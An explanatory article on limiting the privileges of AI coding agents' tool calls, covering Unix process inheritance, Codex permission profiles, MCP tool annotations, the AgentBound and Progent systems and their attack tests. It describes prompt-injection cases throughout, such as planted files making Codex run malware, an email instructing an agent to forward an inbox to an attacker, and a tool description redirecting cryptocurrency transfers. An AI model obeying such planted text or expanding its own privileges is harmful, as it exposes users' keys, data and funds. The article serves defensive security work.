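# Setting and Declaring the Privileges of AI Agents' Tool Calls and Processes

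## How a tool call becomes a process, and whose privileges it has

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly calling tools. It might read a file or run a command, then use the result to pick the next step. Software called the harness receives each tool call, runs it and returns the output to the model. Many tool calls start programs, and every program runs with a set of privileges, meaning the files it may read or change, the programs it may start and the network hosts it may contact. An administrator can fix those privileges in advance, a policy can determine them for each call, or the model can declare which ones it needs. If none of this happens, the program gets the privileges of whoever started the agent.

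That default is too permissive, as a small job shows. A developer asks an agent to run a JavaScript project's tests and then download one missing dependency. The tests need to read and write files in the project's folder, the workspace, but need no network access. The download needs the workspace and a connection to one host, the registry that serves the package. Neither step needs the developer's browser cookies, tax returns or SSH keys (files used to log into other machines). Without a sandbox (enforced limits on what a process can read, write, run or contact), both steps can reach all of them.

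### From the model's output to a running program

Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026) explain in *From model to agent* that a model "only proposes a tool call", written as structured text, which other software then has to execute. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the sequence for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex first sends the model a list of tool definitions. One of them, named shell, takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. To run a project's tests, the model emits a shell call with the command `npm test` and the path of the workspace. Codex starts that command on the developer's machine, appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces an ordinary message instead of a call.

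On Unix systems such as Linux, starting a command typically takes two operations. The first, fork, duplicates the process that calls it. The duplicate, called the child, has its own process number and memory but holds copies of the parent's open files (Linux manual, *fork(2)*). It also inherits copies of the parent's user and group IDs (Linux manual, *credentials(7)*). The kernel, the core of the operating system, uses these IDs to determine which files a process may open.

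The second operation, execve, replaces the program running in the child. Ubuntu's *execve* page stresses that this does not create a new process. The child keeps its real user ID and groups, and its files stay open unless the parent marked them for closing. The parent normally also passes on its environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and access tokens.

So `npm test` runs as the developer. It starts a shell, the shell starts Node.js, Node.js starts the test runner, and the runner starts whatever the tests call for. Each process is started with the same two operations and inherits the developer's user ID without anyone granting it. It makes sense to treat the whole chain as one spawned process, since a limit on npm would be of little use if its child processes could escape it.

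A process can gain privileges it did not inherit by running a program file that has a set-user-ID mark. For such a file, execve switches the process's effective user ID to that of the file's owner. The `sudo` command relies on this to run other commands as the administrator. A process can prevent such a switch by setting its no_new_privs attribute, which makes execve ignore the mark.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that a harness can inspect a tool call and its arguments before execution, but cannot observe a subprocess once it has control. For example, `npm test` runs whatever command the project's package.json file lists under "test". The agent can edit that file, and so can a stranger whose code change the developer accepts. A harness that approves `npm test` by name therefore approves whatever command the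 file contains at that moment. Attackers commonly use this sort of indirection to get past lists of approved commands, so NVIDIA recommends enforcement by the operating system, which covers every process in the sandbox however it started.

Even then, the sandbox may cover less than a user would guess. Bolin notes that in Codex it applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from MCP servers (separate programs that offer tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol) have to enforce their own limits.

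### Ordinary permissions and mandatory access control

Ordinary Unix permissions restrict a process according to the user it runs as. Each file has an owner, who decides who else may read, write or run it. This is called discretionary access control. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines discretionary controls as those that an object's creator may change. These permissions protect one user's files from another reasonably well, but they don't separate developers from their own agents, because both act under the same user ID. The test process can therefore read the developer's SSH keys and even loosen the permissions on them.

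Mandatory access control adds rules from a central policy, which the owner of a file or process cannot override. Android's *SELinux concepts* gives an example from SELinux, a Linux system of this type. Writing directly to a storage device normally requires root, the administrator's account. Under ordinary permissions, an attacker who takes over a process running as root can write to every such device. Under a mandatory policy, that process can write only to the devices the policy allows. A process must pass both the ordinary check and the mandatory one. For agents, a policy could give the test process access to the workspace but not to the SSH keys, even though the same person owns both.

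### Least privilege

The standard answer to how much a policy should permit is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They paired it with a principle they named fail-safe defaults, under which access is denied unless a rule permits it. If a needed permission is left off the list, a legitimate action fails and somebody notices. With a list of prohibitions, a forgotten entry lets the access through, quite possibly for years.

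It is hard to work out which privileges an agent's job requires. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps. An app's developer knows what the app does and can choose its permissions before anyone installs it. An agent has no fixed program to analyse, only a request in ordinary language. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to post a comment saying that the work is finished on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The least-privilege policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and denies it everything else in GitLab and in the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that policy before the request arrived. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change, and by then the agent's context may contain text from strangers.

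The test-and-download job has the same problem. A single fixed set of permissions for both steps has to include access to the registry, so the tests get a network connection they don't need. This is a security risk because the tests will run code from the new package after the download, and that code could send data out through a registry that accepts uploads.

### The confused deputy and prompt injection

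Excess privilege becomes much more dangerous when an outsider can steer the program that holds it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named this problem with a story that Hardy describes as nearly true. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler with a licence to write files in its home directory, so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler open the file because of its licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

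The compiler had the right to access the billing file, although the user did not. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and the rights of the person running it, and no way to specify which one a given write relied on. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler "switch hats", or select one authority before opening a file. A request for the billing file under the user's authority would then fail. This early form of declared privilege soon proved too limited, since some applications needed more than two authorities. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and authorise its use.

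An agent is in the compiler's position, but many more people supply its input. It holds the developer's authority while processing web pages, bug reports and other people's code. Prompt injection is text in such material that the model treats as instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. Programmers fixed a similar weakness in databases by sending commands and data separately. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix and describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A designer should assume that an attacker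 can use the agent's tools directly, and work out how much harm that could do.

This assumption is practical because current agents are still easy to steer. In tests by the security firm Forever Security, instructions planted in a file led Codex to run malware in more than 90% of attempts, and a different attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code about half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). Forever found the Codex file, which a real attacker had written, on a customer's computer, but its researchers wrote the Claude Code file themselves. The figures measure how often the attacks work once such a file is in place, and give little idea of how often ordinary users encounter one.

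*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes the result as privilege escalation. By default an agent acts as a single party with full access to all its tools and data, so anyone who can influence its context can use all of that access. The attack doesn't need a hidden command. In one example from the paper, a user asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it, and the agent finds a fake guide whose steps install malware. Every instruction in the guide looks like what the user asked for, so a filter that searches for suspicious orders would find little. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, Moshe Siman Tov Bustan of the firm Ox Security described the general problem: "The agent already has the permissions it needs."

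David C passes on a remedy from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing someone's text should drop to that person's privileges. Applied strictly, this rule would stop most coding agents from working, because a workspace is full of text by strangers. It is still a good reason to keep an agent's standing privileges low and add to them sparingly.

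### Who sets the privileges

A user or administrator can assign privileges by writing rules before the agent starts. Injected text cannot change those rules as long as the agent cannot edit the files that hold them, so NVIDIA wants all agent writes to such configuration files blocked, with no user-approved exceptions. The drawback is that whoever writes the rules does not yet know the task.

More information is available for a check made at the time of the call, because a person, a program or a second model can examine the actual command before allowing or refusing it. The reviewer still can't see what the command's child processes will do, and people who face many approval prompts tend to start accepting them without reading them.

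The model can instead attach a declaration to the call, stating for instance that the tests need the workspace but no network. Because the model has processed both the request and the project, its estimate may well be better than anyone else's. But it has also processed anything an attacker planted in the project. Christodorescu and colleagues warn against relying on such a component for security, because a check that correctly refuses 99% of the time leaves 1% for attackers to exploit.

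A declaration can nevertheless be useful if it has no power to add anything. Let the ceiling be the most privilege a call or process may have, set by someone other than the model. Then:

**effective privilege = ceiling ∩ declaration**

The sign ∩ means intersection. The declaration and the ceiling are both sets of permitted actions, such as writing to the workspace or connecting to the registry, and the process may take only the actions in both. A declaration therefore cannot grant anything the ceiling excludes. If the declaration lists exactly what a step needs and the ceiling covers it, the process has least privilege for that step. Ceilings also combine by intersection, so an administrator's rules and a check on the individual call can each remove privileges that the other would allow.

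For the example job, suppose the ceiling consists of the workspace and the registry:

| Step | Declaration | Effective privilege | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run tests | workspace | workspace | tests run without a network |
| Download | workspace, registry | workspace, registry | download works |
| Run tests, declaration too wide | whole disk, any host | workspace, registry | tests gain a connection they do not need |
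| Download, declaration too narrow | workspace | workspace | download fails |

If a declaration can only narrow a process's privileges, a false one can't give the process more than the ceiling already allows. At worst, the system loses the extra protection that an accurate declaration would have given. A ceiling that includes access to the SSH keys and the open internet is dangerous with or without declarations. The rule must also cover any child processes, or a child could use privileges that its parent had given up. The rule doesn't specify what a missing declaration means. The principle of fail-safe defaults would suggest treating it as a request for no privileges, but doing so would break every tool that doesn't yet support declarations.

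The guarantee can also fail in a less obvious way. Suppose a harness skips its approval prompt whenever the model declares a command read-only. The declaration appears to narrow the command's privileges, but it also turns off a check, so a false declaration lets through a command that a person might have refused. Whether a declaration is safe depends on everything the system does in response, including the checks it skips.

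A model sometimes has to openly ask for more than the sandbox gives, in a declaration called an escalation request. If the ceiling leaves out the registry, for example, the download cannot succeed until the model makes such a request. Saltzer and Schroeder saw that protection becomes much harder once running programs can request changes to access. To learn whether a user named O'Hara can read a file, one has to ask whether O'Hara may change the file's permissions, then whether O'Hara may change who is allowed to change them, and so on. If a model could approve its own requests, an attacker could gain any access they could get the model to ask for.

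Under their principle of separation of privilege, a lock that needs two keys, held by different parties, stays locked if only one of them is deceived. The model's request can serve as one key, but the other must be held by the developer, an administrator, or a program applying rules that the agent cannot edit. A second model is a weaker choice if it reads the same planted text, which may mislead both.

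## Permissions assigned before the agent starts: profiles and manifests

The simplest way to keep a model from choosing its own privileges is to write them down before it runs. The person running the agent can do this with a permission profile, a named set of file and network rules for the commands the agent starts. A tool's author can do it with a manifest, a file that comes with the tool and lists the privileges it needs.

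### Permission profiles in Codex

OpenAI's *Permissions* describes Codex's permission profiles, which are still in beta. Three are built in. Commands cannot change files under `:read-only`, but under `:workspace` they can write inside the workspace and the system's temporary folders. The third profile, `:danger-full-access`, removes the local sandbox.

Users can define more profiles, usually by extending an existing one and listing only the differences. OpenAI recommends starting from a built-in profile because its protections carry over. For example, a profile that extends `:workspace` keeps the workspace's `.codex` folder read-only, so a command can't rewrite the Codex settings stored there. No profile can extend `:danger-full-access`.

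A file rule gives a path one of three values. `read` permits reading, `write` permits reading and every kind of change, and `deny` blocks both. Network rules allow or deny hosts by name. Here is a profile for the job of running a project's tests and downloading a missing dependency, assuming that the project is in `~/code/shop` and keeps private keys in a folder named `certs`:

```toml
default_permissions = "shop"

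[permissions.shop]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.shop.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"
"~/.npm" = "write"

[permissions.shop.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"certs" = "deny"

[permissions.shop.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.shop.network.domains]
"registry.npmjs.org" = "allow"
```

`:root` means the whole disk, `:minimal` means the system folders that common tools need to run, and `~/.npm` is where npm caches its downloads. The parent profile grants permission to write in the workspace. When several file rules match, Codex applies the one with the most specific path. If two rules name the same path, `deny` overrides `write`, and `write` overrides `read`.

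Suppose the test runner tries to write a report to `coverage/index.html` in the project. Both the `deny` on the whole disk and the inherited `write` on the workspace match that path. The workspace is the more specific path, so the write succeeds.

Next, a test tries to read the developer's SSH key in `~/.ssh`. Only the rule for the whole disk matches, so the read fails. The profile needs that rule because `:workspace` mainly restricts writing. OpenAI's example of a workspace-only profile adds the same rule to stop commands from reading the rest of the disk.

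Finally, a test opens `certs/payment.key`. The `deny` on `certs` is more specific than the `write` on the workspace, so Codex blocks access. If a colleague later added `"~/code/shop/certs" = "write"` to the profile, two rules would name the same folder and `deny` would still take precedence. A rule for `certs/payment.key` itself could allow access, because a more specific path can reopen part of a denied folder. In network rules, however, a `deny` on a host overrides every `allow`, even a more specific one.

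In the network settings, `enabled = true` without any domain rules gives commands full network access, so someone who forgets the last two lines of the profile gives the tests access to the whole internet. This is the reverse of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. If any configuration file that Codex loads still contains the earlier `sandbox_mode` setting, Codex normally follows that setting and ignores the user's chosen profile.

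Even a correct profile lets the tests connect to the registry, though only the download needs to. The developer could write a second profile without network access, but because a profile sets the default for a session, somebody would have to switch profiles between steps.

The operating system enforces the profile only on local commands. MCP servers, browser tools and approved escalations have their own controls. A file written inside the sandbox remains after the command ends. OpenAI advises particular care with writes to build steps, package manager hooks and shell startup files, because another tool or user may later run them outside the sandbox.

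### Limits that users cannot change

A profile that a developer can swap for another is only a default and does little to limit the agent's permissions. Administrators can enforce a limit with a requirements file, which takes precedence over the user's settings. If the file contains an `allowed_permission_profiles` list, Codex denies every profile not on the list, including built-in profiles and any added in future versions. For example, a company that lists only `:read-only` and `shop` blocks `:danger-full-access` without having to name it.

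OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes further limits that administrators can set. They can deny reads of particular paths, such as `~/.ssh`, and users cannot weaken these rules with local settings. Administrators can also write rules that forbid individual commands or require a prompt, but not rules that allow them. Codex applies the most restrictive rule, so these command rules can only remove privileges, as in the intersection of ceiling and declaration.

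The administrator's restrictions have two gaps. On native Windows, denied reads apply to the tools Codex uses to open files directly but not to processes started from a shell, so such a process could read a file that Codex's own file tool could not. The second gap is that Codex keeps a signed copy of the requirements it downloads from OpenAI's servers, but if it has no valid copy and the download fails, it runs without them. A new laptop on a bad connection might start an agent with none of the company's cloud rules. An administrator can avoid this by also installing the requirements as a system file on each machine.

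In May, OpenAI (2026) published some of its own Codex settings, written for the older sandbox modes. Its staff could use the read-only and workspace-write modes, but not full access. Codex could reach OpenAI's domains and Microsoft's login page, could not reach the text-sharing site pastebin.com, and needed approval for unfamiliar domains. OpenAI let some routine commands, such as viewing a code change through GitHub's command-line tool, run outside the sandbox without approval, apparently to avoid constant prompts.

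### What a tool's author declares: MCP annotations

A profile for local commands doesn't cover MCP servers, so their privileges need another source. The obvious candidate is the author, who knows what the server does. When a harness connects to a server, it requests a list of tools. Each entry has a name and a format for its inputs, and may have annotations, which are declarations about how the tool behaves. The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers list four that bear on risk:

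| Annotation | Meaning when true | Assumed if missing | Possible use by a harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool changes nothing | false | skip the confirmation prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | its changes may destroy something, not just add | true | show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | repeating the same call is safe | false | retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | it deals with outside parties, such as websites | true | check the output for untrusted text |

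By default, a harness should assume that a tool without annotations is destructive and interacts with the outside world. Many servers omit the annotations, and harnesses differ in how strictly they apply these defaults.

The protocol doesn't check that annotations are true, so a server can mark a tool read-only even if it deletes files. When the annotations were first proposed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a harness could use a flag it had no reason to trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant in the review, thought that harnesses should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The project compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each harness decide how much weight to give it.

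The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), says a harness must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The documentation for the project's Java software, Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, says more bluntly that a harness should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

According to the maintainers, most harnesses treat a server as trusted once it is installed, which is a low bar. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) points out that the MCP registry admits any server whose publisher proves ownership of a code repository or web domain, with no review of the code. A server can also change its list of tools after installation. In a rug pull attack, the server works normally until the user trusts it, then substitutes a malicious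 tool description.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always requires approval for a tool that its author has marked destructive, even if the tool also has a read-only hint. This is a sensible way to treat labels from an unknown author, because a false destructive mark only adds one unnecessary prompt, whereas a false read-only hint could remove a prompt that mattered. The rule doesn't protect against a server that falsely labels a tool read-only and omits the destructive mark.

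Even honest annotations are limited because they describe tools one at a time. The maintainers cite Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and the ability to send messages out, which together leave an agent open to data theft. A tool that searches email might be harmless in one session but dangerous in another where the agent can also post to websites. A harness could use annotations to detect such a combination and require approval, and several proposals that were open in March 2026 would add the labels needed for this. The maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox to guarantee that a tool cannot send data out.

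### AgentBound: manifests enforced by a container

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) combines an author's declaration with that kind of enforcement. MCP servers often run as child processes of the agent and so inherit the user's privileges. AgentBound gives each server a manifest modelled on an Android app's, then runs the server in a container, an isolated environment that exposes only selected files and network connections.

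To decide which permissions a manifest could declare, the researchers collected 16 uses of agents from 11 papers and matched each to Android permissions. They compared the result with macOS's permission system, dropped items that only make sense on a phone, such as body sensors, and merged near-duplicates. They then added some permissions that desktop programs need, such as running commands and reading environment variables. A manifest contains a short description of the server and a list of these permissions, for example `mcp.ac.filesystem.read` for reading files or `mcp.ac.network.client` for outgoing connections.

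The manifest lists the kinds of access a server needs, and the user chooses the specific files and hosts when the server starts. The server gets only the access that its manifest lists and the user also grants. In the paper's example, an agent writes documentation for a codebase using one server for files and another for web pages. The first manifest lists reading and writing files, and the second lists network access. The user then grants read access to the codebase, write access to the README file and a connection to one documentation site. If the agent asks for something outside the manifest, such as environment variables, AgentBound aborts the run.

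Suppose an attacker adds instructions to a tool's description, directing the model to overwrite every file it reads and send the contents to malicious.org. The model may well follow them, but the overwriting fails because the container has read-only access to the codebase, and the upload fails because malicious.org is not on the list of permitted hosts.

AgentBound implements these limits with Docker, a container system. It makes approved folders visible inside the container and sets only the environment variables the server may have. It looks up the addresses of approved hosts, allows them through a firewall and blocks all other network traffic. It installs the server's package before it restricts the network, so any code the package runs during installation has unrestricted network access. It can only grant or deny access to a whole device, such as the camera. Finer control over devices,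 the clipboard and location would require a separate trusted program, which the researchers have not built.

#### Generating manifests

Few server developers will write a manifest for a system that nobody uses yet, so the researchers had language models write them. GPT-5 mini read each server's code and documentation five times, each time drafting a manifest that gave a reason for every capability. GPT-5 then merged the five drafts, consulting the code again. The software rejected any capability outside the fixed vocabulary.

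The researchers took the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars from a directory of about 6,000 and downloaded 296 of them intact. They then generated two sets of manifests for these servers, one with AgentBound's vocabulary and one with Android's, for $99.25. In the AgentBound set, 83.1% of servers needed outgoing network access, 79.6% needed to read environment variables, 74.1% to read files and 49.3% to write them.

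The headline accuracy of 80.9% means that maintainers accepted the manifest in 17 of 21 verdicts. The researchers posted manifests to the maintainers of 96 servers, and 74% never replied. Of those who did, 17 accepted the manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. Maintainers who reply may not be typical, but their objections were useful. One wanted access limited to named environment variables, and another noted that the server had no need to read local files.

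In a second, more informative comparison, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, which took each of them about eight hours. The generated manifests agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 capabilities, or 96.4%. Even an empty manifest would agree on most capabilities, because most servers need only a few of the 17 compared, so exact matches are a more useful measure. Of the 48 generated manifests, 28 (58%) were identical to the handwritten ones, and another 14 differed by one capability. The worst, for a server named Clerk, was wrong on four.

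Of the 29 errors, 23 were omissions, which users will probably notice when something fails. The other six were unnecessary capabilities, which are more worrying for security. About two in five manifests needed a correction, so an author should treat the generated version as a draft.

#### Attacks and overhead

The researchers first built a server that steals SSH keys. Without a sandbox, it succeeded. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it, and when file access was also restricted, it could not read the key.

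They then tried 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped eight completely. A ninth combined several attacks, and AgentBound stopped those that targeted files or other system resources. One of the eight was a copy of a Google Maps server whose code hid a second address as a list of character codes. The container allowed connections only to Google's address, so it blocked the second one even though it was disguised in the code.

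The remaining five attacks stayed within permissions the servers legitimately had, or manipulated the model without touching system resources. In one, a server for telling the time had a description instructing the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through a different server. The time server did nothing unusual, and the transfer tool contacted its normal network address, but with the wrong recipient. In another, an attacker could insert commands into a database query. The server needed database access to function, so a manifest could not have removed it.

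These results show that a container can restrict a server to the permissions in an accurate manifest, but they don't show what happens when an attacker writes the manifest. The researchers wrote the manifests for 11 of the 15 servers by hand and used ones generated from the benign originals for the other four. A malicious author could declare file and network access for a weather tool. Protection would then depend on the user refusing to grant that access, or on a company reviewing manifests before installation.

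The container slows a server only slightly. In the researchers' tests, it added between about 90 and 430 milliseconds to startup, depending on the server and the computer. After that, common operations such as reading a file took on average 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on Linux, too little to notice next to the time a model takes to respond.

### How much excess privilege MCP servers have

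Several groups have looked for excess privilege in MCP servers, but their results are not very precise. Bühler and colleagues cite Li and colleagues, who surveyed 2,562 servers and found that the servers often had access to sensitive resources without good reason. They also cite Hasan and colleagues, who ran a conventional security scanner on 1,899 servers and found vulnerabilities in around 7%. Exposed credentials were the most common flaw, followed by missing access control. Errico and colleagues also consider MCP tools over-privileged, but do not measure by how much.

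*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes a tool that checks servers for risky capabilities before deployment. One part searches code and tool descriptions for text patterns that suggest risk, such as a Python command that starts another program. Another part runs the server in a container, feeds it hostile inputs and records what it does. In a test on nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the text search found the two written in Python but missed the seven in JavaScript, which it can't yet analyse. Running the servers exposed all nine. Since many MCP servers use JavaScript, this is a good argument for testing behaviour as well as reading code.

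The tool also flagged 367 of 491 samples from a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions. These samples are attacks, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary servers have too much privilege. In addition, a scanner can detect that a server writes files, but not whether it needs to. Excess privilege is what a server can do beyond what it needs, so measuring it requires a statement of those needs.

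AgentBound's manifests give a rough estimate of how many servers can do more than they need to. They suggest that about half of popular servers don't need to write files (49.3% do), about a quarter don't need to read them, and about a sixth don't need outgoing connections. A server that runs as an ordinary child process under the user's account can normally do all three. The generated manifests contain some errors, but few enough that the estimate is unlikely to be far off.

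### A manifest fits a tool, not a task

Manifests work best for tools with a narrow purpose, because the tool's author can know in advance what access it will need. A weather server needs network access to one or two hosts and no access to files, whatever the user asks.

A shell tool is the opposite case, and coding agents rely on it more than any other tool. Its manifest has to include running commands, reading and writing files, reading environment variables and using the network, because some task will need each of them. Bühler and colleagues found a small version of this problem when they generated manifests with Android's vocabulary. A few servers appeared to need permission to read text messages or use a camera, because they controlled a connected phone through a command-line program. In AgentBound's vocabulary, these servers needed only the capability to run commands, which covers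 both making a phone call and running a project's tests.

Annotations don't help with a shell tool either. An honest author would have to mark it as not read-only, possibly destructive and open to the outside world, which is what a harness should assume about any tool without annotations. The command `ls`, which lists files, would get the same warning as `rm`, which deletes them. The Model Context Protocol group that works on annotations has not yet decided whether to allow them to change from one call to the next.

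The user's choices at startup can narrow a shell tool's manifest. For the test-and-download job, AgentBound could restrict the shell to the workspace and the registry. This is the same upper limit as in the Codex profile, and it has the same defect.

One remedy is to split the tool. A tool that only runs tests could have a manifest without network access, and one that only downloads packages could have access to the registry, so each step would have roughly the privileges it needs. This is worth doing for everyday operations, but nobody can write a separate tool for every command a developer might want, and an agent without a general shell would be much less useful. For other commands, the limits have to depend on the particular call, as in Progent, a system that checks a tool call's arguments against rules before the harness runs it.

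## Policies and labels that judge each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) sits between an agent and its tools, so it can refuse a call before it runs. The researchers chose that position because a tool call has a fixed structure, with a tool name and typed arguments, whereas a model's reasoning is free text. No model takes part in the decision, and the same call under the same policy always gets the same result, whatever led the agent to make it.

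### How Progent checks a call

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule names one tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments. A condition can compare values, test whether a value is in a list, check a list's length, or match text against a pattern.

When a call arrives, Progent checks the rules for that tool in order, starting with the forbid rules, and applies the first one whose conditions hold. If no rule applies, Progent blocks the call, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

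After refusing a tool call, the system can stop the agent, ask the user what to do, or return a message to the model in place of the tool's output. In their experiments, Shi and colleagues returned a message with the reason for the refusal and an instruction to try other tools or arguments and continue the user's task. An agent that has started to follow planted instructions therefore gets an error and can still finish the task.

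Here is a policy for running a project's tests and downloading a missing dependency, in a lightly simplified form of Progent's notation. It assumes that the harness has a shell tool with the arguments `command` and `workdir`, and that the user has named the missing package, a date library called `dayjs`:

```
forbid shell when { not (workdir = "/home/dev/code/shop") },
    fallback return "Work only in the project folder."
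allow shell when { command = "npm test" }
allow shell when { command = "npm install dayjs" }
```

In the project folder, `npm test` matches the first allow rule and runs. In the developer's home folder, the forbid rule blocks it, even though the allow rule also matches. A command that prints the developer's SSH key matches no rule, so Progent blocks it by default. Progent also blocks `npm test && curl evil.example`, because the equals sign requires the whole command to match. It is easy to make the mistake of writing a pattern that accepts anything beginning with `npm test`, which would let this command through.

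The policy controls which commands start, but not what they can do afterwards. Both commands run with whatever privileges the harness gives them, so the tests still have a network connection if the download has one.

### Policies drafted by a model

Few people would write even three rules for every task, so Progent has a model write them. The model writes the first draft from only the list of tools and the user's request. If the user is honest, as Shi and colleagues assume, no attacker's text can reach the model at this stage. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents make it practical for the first time to set least privilege for each task. Companies settled for permissions based on job roles because nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the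 permissions when the task is assigned.

However, the request often doesn't contain enough information. In the main example from the Progent paper, a user asks an agent to do what Alice's email "TODOs for the week" says. The first policy can allow only a search for that email. The task in the email is to summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent now needs tools for reading email, looking up the Slack account and sending the message. One of the recent emails also contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. The agent therefore gets both the task that requires more tools and the attacker's instruction from the text of emails.

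Progent therefore limits what a new draft can change. After each tool call, a model first decides whether the policy might need an update, without seeing the call's result. If so, the model drafts a new policy with the result in view, and at this point planted text can mislead it. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can hold together, then compares the drafts. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. The new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

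**A(P′) ⊆ A(P)**

which means that the old policy already allowed every call the new one allows. Any other update is an expansion and needs approval. In the example, adding the three tools is an expansion, while restricting Slack messages to the user's own account is a narrowing. Permission to email Eve would be another expansion, so a deceived model can't add it unnoticed. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. It resembles the intersection of ceiling and declaration, in that the model can remove privileges but needs someone else to add them.

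Other systems also derive policies from the task. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), Conseca uses only context designated as trusted, while DRIFT can revise its constraints during the run. Shi and colleagues object that both rely on a model's draft without this kind of deterministic check.

The solver can detect that an update adds privilege, but not whether the addition is a good idea. Suppose the user asks for "the missing dependency" without naming it. If the first policy allows only `npm test`, and the test output shows that `dayjs` is missing, somebody has to approve the install. The approval request would look much the same if an attacker had planted the name of a malicious package in the output. A looser first policy that allows `npm install` with any package name is worse, because choosing the malicious package then narrows the policy, and Progent applies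 that update without anyone's approval.

Organisations can add fixed rules that Progent evaluates before the model's policy. If a fixed rule forbids a call, nothing the model writes can permit it. The paper also states that the combined policy never allows more than the fixed rules do, but its algorithm doesn't guarantee this, because a call that no fixed rule covers passes to the model's policy, which may allow it. An administrator who wants to limit what the model's policy can allow must therefore write rules that forbid every call outside that limit. Fixed rules that allow calls also need care, because they permit a call even when the model's policy would block it.

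### How well Progent works

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks that plant malicious instructions in the output of an agent's tools. AgentDojo has banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, and Agent Security Bench (ASB) has ten other scenarios. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and only 1.0% with it. On ASB, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of tools the task needed. Handwritten rules reduced the ASB rate to zero.

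The researchers report that agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it on both benchmarks. When they tried other models as the agent on AgentDojo, task completion without an attack stayed level or fell slightly, and completion under attack improved. They had allowed harmless read-only tools by hand on AgentDojo, which left the model less to do to write a usable policy.

They also varied how Progent handled updates on AgentDojo:

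| Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| First policy only, no updates | 2.5% |
| All updates accepted | 1.0% |
| Narrowings accepted, expansions refused | slightly below 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Most of the protection comes from the first policy, which the model writes before it has seen any untrusted text. The headline figure of 1.0% comes from the setting that accepts every update, so monotonic confinement did not contribute to it. *The Same Zero* (2026) similarly classes Progent's check on calls as a designed policy and only its check on updates as backed by a theorem. The 0% in the last row assumes a careful reviewer who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients. The reviewer would have few updates to check, since only 6% were expansions.

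These benchmarks use fixed attacks, which is a weakness. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers attacked twelve earlier defences, knowing how each worked. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success on such benchmarks, but most failed more than 90% of the time against these new attacks. Those defences tried to detect malicious text or train the model to resist it, and a fixed rule should be harder to get around. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks on Progent's policy updates, including a planted instruction to allow all tools, and found only a marginal increase in attack success.

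Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack tailored to Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but they tried only one handwritten attack template on a weak model.

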